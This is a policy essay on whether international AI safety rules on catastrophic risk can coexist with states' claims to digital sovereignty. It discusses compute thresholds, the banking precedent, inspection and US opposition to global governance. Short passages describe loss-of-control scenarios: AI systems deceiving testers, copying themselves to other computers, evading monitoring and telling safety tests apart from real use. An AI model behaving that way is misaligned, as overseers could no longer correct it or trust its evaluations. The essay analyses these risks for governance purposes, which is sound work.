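# Can catastrophic-risk framings of AI survive contests over digital sovereignty?

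## The question and its terms

In recent years governments have tried to prevent disasters involving artificial intelligence (AI), such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, or a system that its operators can no longer stop. They have also sought control over the AI that their societies depend on, much of which comes from a few companies in the United States and China. A large enough disaster would cross borders, so governments that fear one have reason to want common rules, but the wish for control encourages national rules, data centres and models. Whether common safety rules can survive the contest over control is an open question. The internet is a partial precedent, since it still runs on shared names, numbers and protocols even though states have fought over it since the 1990s.

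The catastrophic-risk framing presents AI policy as mainly a matter of preventing rare, very large harms. Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to authority over the digital systems its society uses, or to independence in them.

Some governments support both the catastrophic-risk framing of AI and digital sovereignty. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments, including Finland, France and the Netherlands, and nine companies that signed a text on 9 November 2026 about dangerous misuse of AI and loss of control over it. A year earlier, those three countries had joined the other 24 EU members in adopting a declaration on digital sovereignty in Berlin, as the Austrian business alliance Initiative Digitale Souveränität notes in *Ein Jahr „Europäische Erklärung zur Digitalen Souveränität“* (2026). Four days after the Paris signing,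 EU leaders met in Dublin and discussed both how to build up Europe's AI industry and how to handle the risks, as Euronews reported in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

### The catastrophic-risk framing

The framing is a choice of emphasis. A government can accept that AI can also put people out of work, leak their data or discriminate against them, and still organise its policy around the rare disaster. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice by concentrating on risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The report is the second edition of a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It still includes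 effects on jobs, so it is broader than the strict form of the framing.

The most exact definition is a legal one, in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency law for developers of frontier models. A catastrophic risk under that law is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

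- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

The European Union has a slightly different list. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The EU calls these "systemic risks", which is confusing because Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of wide AI deployment on jobs and human autonomy.

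A Chinese-led group has adopted some of this vocabulary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sorts AI risks into five areas. It reserves "catastrophic and existential" for risks that are widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's long-term survival. Under that heading it lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It lists criminal misuse and failures of critical systems separately and treats them as more pressing today. The study carries a disclaimer that it represents no country's position. It is evidence of the views of the experts and companies who contributed, including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, and only indirect evidence of the Chinese government's views.

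All of these lists include loss of control. California and the EU both name weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and Qiao's group lists something similar, the spread of dangerous capabilities. There is less agreement on how severe the harm must be. Fifty-one serious injuries would meet California's threshold, while the Chinese-led study is concerned with the survival of humanity. The sources also differ on military use. The Chinese-led study leaves it out, and California exempts lawful activity of the US federal government, but Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, counts military misuse among the extreme risks that most need a binding agreement.

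Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is probably the least familiar item. Bengio and colleagues consider only severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they describe three conditions for such a case. The system would need the ability to undermine oversight, for instance by deceiving its testers or copying itself to other computers. It would also need a tendency to use that ability, and someone would have to deploy it where it had the access and opportunity to do harm. Some experts think the result could be as bad as human extinction, while others find the whole scenario implausible. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field.

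### Digital sovereignty and its three kinds

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how states came to assert authority over the internet, which early enthusiasts had thought no state could control. China went furthest, building the Great Firewall, which filters foreign websites, and imposing restrictions that drove out Google and Yahoo. In a 2010 white paper it set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty", in which sovereignty means the authority of the state. In Europe, "sovereignty" has a broader sense that includes a whole society's power to choose. Nigel Shadbolt, a member of the British government's Council for Science and Technology, told a conference in the Netherlands that "it's about having the ability to make a choice", according to *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty*, Shao's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency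 Xinhua.

For AI, the claim covers a model and everything it depends on, including minerals, electricity, chips, data centres and data. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could supply all of that alone, and few seem to be trying. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better name for what most governments want. Companies also use the phrase "sovereign AI", mostly to mean technical and organisational control over their own systems, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The contest over common rules, however, is about the claims of states.

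Stauffacher separates three such claims. Infrastructure sovereignty is the claim to control data centres, cloud services and computing power. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a current example, would restrict foreign cloud providers' role in sensitive work, which Huynh explains would mean higher costs and, for a while, weaker systems (*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, 2026). Malaysia instead hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can leave either provider, though Huynh points out that this may expose machines in Malaysia to American and Chinese law.

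Capability sovereignty is the claim to build leading models at home. India's government has set up the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.14 billion. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) describe the mission as combining state-backed computing power with multilingual tools from private firms. One of these firms, Sarvam AI, developed what Singh and Sengupta call India's first sovereign large language model. They still rate India as weaker in models than in data and computing power.

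Regulatory sovereignty is the claim to set one's own rules. This report's example is the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that helps companies comply with it, because the EU applies them to foreign models as well as European ones. The code is also a leading example of the catastrophic-risk framing. Because the same text can be both a safety rule and a sovereignty claim, it is hard to tell from the text alone which of the two a government cares about.

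Stauffacher thinks these claims differ in how much they hinder international coordination. Control over infrastructure is mostly about resilience and is fairly compatible with coordination. The ambition to build frontier models does more damage, since a state in a race has less reason to accept outside limits, and separate national rules fragment regulation most directly. The distinction is useful, though actual policies often combine these claims. The Cloud and AI Development Act regulates infrastructure, and the IndiaAI Mission funds computing power as well as models. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue in *Programmable Sovereignty* that a state with rules but no computing power of its own is exposed because whoever owns the technology can withdraw it, which suggests that the claims also depend on one another.

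### Who runs the internet

No single body runs the internet. It consists of tens of thousands of networks that belong to companies, universities and governments. These networks connect through technical coordination, meaning the names, numbers, protocols and procedures they share.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, manages the top of the naming system. It decides which endings, such as .org, may exist and who operates them, and it maintains the contents of the root, the master list where every name lookup starts. ICANN also allocates large blocks of the numerical addresses that identify machines online to five regional registries, one each for Africa; the Asia-Pacific; Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia; Latin America and most of the Caribbean; and North America. The registries are non-profit associations whose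 members are mainly the network operators that need the addresses.

The protocols, the technical rules for how machines exchange data, come largely from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has no formal membership or voting. Engineers take part as individuals, argue by email and at meetings, and publish a standard once they reach "rough consensus". Adoption is voluntary, but network operators follow the standards because a machine that uses other rules cannot exchange data with the rest.

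The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) began in 1865 as a union of telegraph administrations and is now the UN agency for telecommunications. It allocates radio frequencies, coordinates satellite orbits and issues telecommunications standards. Companies and universities can join its technical work, but only states vote on its treaties. It does not run the domain name system or distribute internet addresses.

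The ITU uses multilateral governance, in which governments make the decisions, usually with one vote for each state. ICANN, the IETF and the registries use multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments decide jointly, in a mixture that varies from body to body. At ICANN, for example, governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board can reject their advice if it explains why. The ITU's arrangement favours small states, whose votes count for as much as those of large ones, and a treaty can bind those who join it. Multistakeholder bodies favour whoever can keep sending experts to meetings, which has tended to mean companies and engineers from rich countries, but they also give the people who must carry out a decision a part in making it.

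In 2026, advisers to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting with no decision-making power, argued over the word "governing" in a proposed conference theme. Some feared it sounded too close to "government", according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a bulletin from DENIC, the registry for German domain names.

AI has no settled arrangement of either type. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported. According to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), the US government rejects that dialogue. In Paris, company chiefs and heads of government signed, but no civil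 society group or engineers' body did. The Paris signatories look partly to an international network of AI safety or security institutes for comparable testing methods. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

### What would count as survival

Governments could abandon the catastrophic-risk framing openly, keep its language but promise nothing, or make promises and drop them under pressure. Three tests help distinguish these outcomes.

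The first is whether rival states still describe the risk in the same terms. Agreement among allies is weak evidence, since they have other reasons to repeat one another's language. A shared phrase is also not enough by itself, because states can use "catastrophic" to describe very different harms.

The second test is whether rival states still make commitments about the risk. A commitment must specify who will do what, so that others could notice a failure to act. In the declaration from the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, and the signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format. Both are commitments, but the signatories' statement that they "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting is not, because it specifies no action. Neither the United States nor China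 signed, so the declaration is little evidence of whether rivals make such commitments.

The hardest test is whether the commitments hold when a sovereignty dispute makes them hard to keep. A state might, for instance, have promised to share its safety tests with a country that has since cut off its supply of chips. An agreement that has never faced such a dispute remains untested. Events in June 2026 gave a partial example of one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, reports that on 12 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice and withdrew both models worldwide because it could not put the required controls in place in time. The suspension was brief, but it gave Brussels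 a new reason to seek technological sovereignty, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The episode had drawn attention to dangerous capabilities, but Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes the main reaction abroad as alarm at an American "kill switch".

### Four views

Some writers hold that states can protect a narrow core of common rules on catastrophic risks, provided each state decides everything else for itself; Stauffacher's three-layer proposal is one version. Others expect sovereignty disputes to turn safety rules into tools of regulatory competition, with states using their own rules to gain markets, influence or independence from one another. A third view is that sovereignty will support safety rules, because a state that insists on authority over AI has its own reasons to keep AI systems under human control. A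 fourth view is that countries without advanced AI will not accept limits on it until they have secure access to it.

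## The case for a separate core of safety rules

Stauffacher thinks sovereignty is blamed too much for the weakness of AI diplomacy. On this account, governments have repeatedly made the mistake of negotiating over "AI" as a whole, which brings in speech rules, data policy and industrial subsidies, although national systems conflict at only a few points. If governments negotiated over those points alone, they could still disagree about everything else.

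### The three layers

The binding layer would cover potentially catastrophic risks that inherently cross borders. Stauffacher lists loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations and have shown capability well beyond the prior state of the art. That threshold is ten to a hundred times the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, so the rules would exclude most general-purpose models. States would negotiate the rules in the UN's Global Dialogue, and a UN scientific panel on AI would review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

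A more extensive layer of voluntary technical cooperation sits below this. It includes common methods for testing models, a common format for incident reports, standards for documenting models, and mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's safety assessment. Stauffacher expects states and developers to join because diverging from common standards would be expensive. AI safety institutes, the OECD and the ITU would do the work and could start before any treaty exists.

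Each state keeps control of everything else, including rules on deployment and content, requirements to keep data in the country, government purchasing and industrial strategy. Stauffacher compares this arrangement to federalism, where differences between jurisdictions show which rules work.

National discretion helps make the binding layer acceptable. A government worried that a safety treaty could expand to cover its media law or subsidies would have a written limit to cite. The rules would also depend on what a system can do, not who built it, so American, Chinese, European and open models would all face the same obligations. Stauffacher adds that most states will want access to the technology as part of the agreement.

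### The banking precedent

The design comes from a bank regulation scheme introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. The scheme identifies "global systemically important banks", whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, runs it with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a sample of banks report figures to their national supervisors, and each bank gets a score based on its figures. A bank that scores above the cut-off goes on the list, in a "bucket" that determines how much extra capital it must hold against losses. Supervisors can also use their judgement to place a bank in a different bucket from the one its score implies. Stauffacher's threshold copies this mixture, using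 training compute as the number and judgement to assess demonstrated capability.

The November 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 banks, five of them owned by the Chinese state, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is in the same bucket as Citigroup and Bank of America. Chinese and American banks still share one scoring system after years of trade disputes between their governments, which is good evidence that a narrow scheme can survive a wider dispute.

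The banking record is weaker evidence for a binding scheme. Under its charter, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force, though members are expected to write its standards into their own law. Its membership is also limited, with 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by the Polish financial supervisor, KNF. Stauffacher, by contrast, wants a binding instrument that the whole UN membership can negotiate. The banking record gives more support to his voluntary layer, or to an informal agreement among the few states that host the leading developers.

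The agreement on banks was also less narrow than Stauffacher describes. The Basel Committee had set common capital minimums for internationally active banks since 1988, and the surcharge for systemic banks was added to them. The Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026) still treats the general rules and the surcharge separately. Supervisors therefore had two decades of practice with common capital rules before they agreed on special treatment for the largest banks, while AI regulators have had no comparable practice.

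The scheme has also faced regulatory competition. In March 2026 US agencies proposed changes that would cut capital requirements for the largest banks by a net 4.8%, whereas a Biden-era plan under the Basel standards would have raised them by 19% (Roland 2026, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*). Critics of the earlier plan had said that a large increase could weaken American banks against foreign rivals (Bloomberg, *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*). But the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest US banks, calculates in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that American surcharges would stay above the Basel standard even if the Federal Reserve went further than it proposes. If so, the competition has been over how far to exceed the common minimum, and the minimum itself has held, which is about as much as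 a narrow core of AI rules could be expected to achieve.

### Other proposals for a short list

Stauffacher takes the list of extreme risks from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank. The ICT4Peace Foundation helped launch the report in Geneva in July 2026. The report's main claim is that governments are already moving towards similar safeguards without negotiating them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives examples. South Korea's AI law, a Chinese technical framework and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress all use a threshold near 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced systems.

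This would help treaty negotiators, who would not have to invent a definition. But governments with similar national rules have not made a commitment to each other, and any of them can repeal its own. In January 2025, for example, the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 US executive order that also used the 10^26 figure.

The Strategic Foresight Group would turn the similarities into a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with five parts, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes:

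- an accord that defines unacceptable uses;
- a protocol with common standards for identifying and managing frontier risks;
- an exchange for reports of incidents and near misses;
- an insurance facility, on the theory that insurers would demand strict safety standards before they covered a high-risk system;
- a "two-key" procedure for the most dangerous scientific models, which would need approval from both the developer and an independent body before release.

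The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a similar conclusion from the failure of the broad approach at the Paris summit of February 2025. The summit combined safety with investment, inclusion and much else, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), he argued that work on extreme risks should continue in separate channels, with its own technical and security experts. Cooperation needs American support, and an administration hostile to broad regulation might still accept rules confined to the most advanced models.

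Supporters of a separate core have not agreed on which risks it should cover. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), which announces the report's launch, describes safeguards against two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of control. Elsewhere, ICT4Peace summarises the same report as covering four risks: cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Stauffacher leaves out manipulation and adds military harm.

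The core seems more likely to last if it leaves out manipulation, even though the EU's code of practice treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Stauffacher assigns content to national discretion, and a common rule on AI persuasion would give foreign governments a say in what counts as propaganda. That would reopen one of the oldest sovereignty disputes about the internet.

### The argument's premises

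The case for separation rests on three premises. First, catastrophic harms cross borders, so no state can protect itself alone. Second, no state gains from these harms, so even rivals want to prevent them. Third, a narrow rule limits a state's autonomy only slightly, so a government can accept it without giving up its claim to sovereignty. If all three are true, a state has much to gain from common rules and little reason to refuse them.

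The strongest claim is that the harms cross borders. An engineered epidemic would spread between countries, and an AI system that copied itself between servers could too. But not everything that existing laws call catastrophic would cross a border. An AI-assisted attack on one chemical plant could kill more than 50 people, which would meet California's threshold, without affecting any other country. A core of safety rules based on cross-border harm would therefore have to be narrower than the California law.

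No state gains from these disasters, but a state can gain from conduct that makes them more likely. According to the article that GCSP republished, government threat-intelligence teams have already documented hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks. Those states evidently see a benefit. Military uses raise the same problem. Nobody wants loss of control, but a government might still accept some risk of it to stay ahead of a rival. Stauffacher argues that no country loses much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. But a treaty can only forbid conduct, such as deploying a model before anyone has tested it, and a country can benefit from that conduct.

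Ó hÉigeartaigh offers a more modest starting point that avoids part of this difficulty. China, the United States and Britain could begin by sharing ways to secure models against theft and misuse. Each has far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal or terrorist group has, so all three lose if such a group takes over a powerful model. Their interests seem to overlap most on this part of the core, but it would not restrain their own cyber operations or their race to build stronger systems.

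A rule that covers few systems can still intrude deeply on the states that own them. Most countries have no system near the threshold and would give up nothing today. The rule would mainly restrict the United States, China and perhaps a few others, and it would limit their capability sovereignty, the claim that Stauffacher himself considers hard to reconcile with outside limits. Under the two-key procedure, an independent body could block the release of a country's most advanced scientific model. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI that also grades its controls by risk, would prohibit the development of AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. It suggests a council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes.

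### A compute threshold in practice

Stauffacher's threshold can be tested on the models of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the operation count includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

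The proposed rule requires both large compute and new capability, so none of those models would come under it, however capable they were. Four invented models show how the two conditions interact:

| Training operations | Capability well beyond the prior state of the art? | Covered if the line is 10^26? | Covered if the line is 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
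| 2 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^27 | No, it equals a rival's earlier model | No | No |

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. An earlier guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, put Mythos at around 10^27. If these outsiders are right, a threshold of 10^26 would cover Anthropic's strongest models, while a threshold of 10^27 might cover hardly any, so the choice within Stauffacher's range would determine whether the treaty applied to much at all.

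More efficient training methods would also move models below the threshold. In Nesov's hypothetical case, a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and new methods make training three times as efficient. The same model would then need 10^26 operations, and any further gain would put it below the threshold with its dangerous abilities unchanged. Stauffacher foresees this and asks for periodic review. But each lowering of the threshold would bring in more developers, including smaller ones, and weaken the assurance that the rules concern only a handful of systems.

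The capability condition also has a gap, shown in the last row of the table. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Read literally, the threshold would exclude such a model because its abilities were no longer new, even though far more people could now misuse them. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would work better than a comparison with the prior state of the art.

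### What capability tests would require

The obvious repair is to drop the compute figure and regulate by capability alone. Kaplan makes a related argument in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies might adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

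Compute has a great advantage as a measure between rival states because a count of operations reveals little about how a model works. But outsiders need disclosure to get an accurate count. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Auditors could do better with access to company records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip time and purpose of every workload, so that auditors can see how much goes to making models more capable. They judge the basic version too easy to cheat, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

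Capability tests would require much more. States would first have to agree on the tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Some tests would be secret, since a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues found that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use, so inspectors could not rely on a model's answers. They would want to see how the developer trained and monitored the model, and they would also need to know about unreleased models. Anthropic's December disclosure included three of these, and the newest scored well above anything the company had released.

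*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, indicates how difficult such access can be even between cooperative parties. METR had a high level of access when it examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory, or American inspectors in a Chinese one, would be working for the rival from which the developer wanted to keep its methods. Military work in the same data centres would make access harder still, and Stauffacher acknowledges that armed forces already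 use commercial cloud infrastructure.

States could follow the banking model instead, with each government testing its own developers and the others accepting the results. That would need little foreign inspection but a great deal of trust. A bank's hidden losses tend to come out when it cannot pay its debts, but a dangerous AI ability that a government has concealed might come out only when someone uses it. Evaluators from a third country are a possible compromise. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests that states on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help build a common understanding of the risks. Washington and Beijing might admit experts from these states more readily than each other's, but both would still have to act on findings without seeing all the evidence.

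## The case that sovereignty disputes will absorb safety rules

Trouble over inspectors is only one reason to doubt that a safety rule can be kept separate from the wider contest over AI. The Trump administration objects in principle to governing AI above the national level. Other critics would welcome international rules but expect rival states to block them or use them for other purposes.

### Washington's objection

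The US position is that governments may discuss the dangers of AI together, but each must govern AI itself. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out this position in September 2026, after the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. He wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

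Earlier that month the United States hosted technology ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official said Washington would press the members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

One American argument at the meeting was that an "FDA for AI", which would have to approve systems before release as the FDA does new medicines, would delay products (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, said that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI (Curi, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push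 to Avoid New AI Regulators*). Huang's argument bears most directly on the catastrophic-risk framing, which is mainly about harms that have not happened yet. A government that followed his argument strictly could not act until a catastrophe had happened.

G20 ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. It also calls on them to rely on existing law where they can, to keep new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider the downsides of delaying adoption. In a longer statement, the ministers said they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks". Read generously, the principles leave room for a national rule on loss of control of AI, which is arguably a new problem that existing law cannot handle.

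Washington seems willing to consider checks on dangerous AI models as long as no one else has authority over them. In November, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include strict American rules. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, and Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) both report that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would rule out only international rules. The narrower version fits better with Kratsios's statement, and with Curi's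 report that the White House had finished a framework, still unpublished in September, for reviewing some frontier models before release.

### Pessimism about politics

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, make a similar forecast without sharing the objection. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they blame the main players' incentives for the failure of global rules and doubt that better summits or clearer principles would help. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept outsiders' access to its companies' models and training processes. Countries in between worry about losing access to frontier technology, which makes them less keen on strict rules. They add that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to leave only what the most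 reluctant member will accept.

The report accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, which sounds close to Stauffacher's proposal. But it is most pessimistic about binding, enforceable limits on frontier development, and his top layer would contain such limits.

### Four ways a dispute absorbs a rule

Any definition of a dangerous model determines which companies bear the cost of the rule. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France and Germany successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie many products. They cited competitiveness, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. France later signed the Paris declaration on AI safety, so a government can be concerned about both competitiveness and safety.

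Rivals would find it harder to agree on which models a safety rule should cover. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to regulate only the most dangerous models and had to decide how to identify them. A rule based on very large training runs would mostly affect American companies, which have the most computing power. A rule based on releasing highly capable models for anyone to download would mostly affect Chinese companies. Both rules make sense as safety measures, but each government could be sincere about the danger and still favour the one that burdened the other's industry.

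Inspection creates a different problem, because it can expose the kind of secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, even when everyone acts in good faith. An inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, would have the model, but even one who copied nothing could learn a lot. For example, an inspector checking a laboratory's shutdown procedure might notice that its latest model needed only a third of the expected chips, and a rival would gain just from knowing that this was possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite no Chinese source for their view that Beijing cannot accept such access, but it is plausible, and American laboratories would probably be as reluctant. A state could refuse inspectors to hide a dangerous model or to protect a training method, and outsiders could not tell which from the refusal alone.

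Governments also need somewhere to negotiate, and the host gains influence. The US government organised the Chapel Hill meeting and proposed the principles. The guests Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited to speak in person came from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes the unanimous endorsement as a win for the administration and Silicon Valley. The headline of 申's *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese state-run news portal, accuses the United States of hiding self-interest in the principles.

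But the host got less than it asked for. The Star describes the principles as telling countries to avoid new regulatory bodies, but the text contains no such request and is not binding. American influence affected the agenda and vocabulary more than governments' obligations. China had a similar opportunity as host of APEC in November, when President Xi Jinping announced $20 million for cooperation in the forum and plans for institutions in fields that included digital technology and cross-border data flows. A host's influence might harm a safety forum more than a trade forum, since a state that suspected the host of steering the risk assessments would have a reason to reject them.

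The last mechanism is what Kratsios calls "drift," in which a body with a narrow task takes on others. The G20 is a partial example. During the 2008 financial crisis it became the main forum for global economic governance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. By September 2026 its ministers were agreeing on intellectual property for AI, technical standards, workforce training and supply chains, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). But no treaty had limited the G20 to banking, and its longer agenda has not given it power to enforce anything.

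Even a body with a written limit could widen its reach. Suppose an international agency's only task is to prevent loss of control, and it starts by asking whether developers can shut down their models. To find out, it needs to know where copies of each model are running, so it requests records from cloud providers. Some copies belong to customers, so it asks who the customers are. Every request serves the original purpose, yet the agency ends up with a detailed view of a country's data centres and the businesses that use them, which is a matter of infrastructure sovereignty. The country could cite Stauffacher's list of reserved national powers in protest, but the list would not settle whether the records fell inside the agency's task.

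### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, probably after a disaster. A shock focuses attention and weakens the usual vetoes, but only for a while. They expect lasting rules to follow if the problem is undeniable, the harm affects all the major powers alike, technical experts in the field already have authority, and institutions for coordination already exist.

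Chernobyl is their most relevant comparison, although they discuss it only briefly. The 1986 accident led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and states negotiated them at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first, adopted five months later, requires governments to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. This is good evidence that a disaster can bring rivals to agree, at least on a modest duty.

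The 2008 financial crisis fits the conditions best. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to act, and they created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules. But they were tightening a system of common capital rules that was already two decades old, rather than starting one. A defender of the thesis could correctly answer that the Basel Committee itself grew out of bank failures in 1974, but most fields have had an earlier crisis, and if any of them counts, the thesis explains very little.

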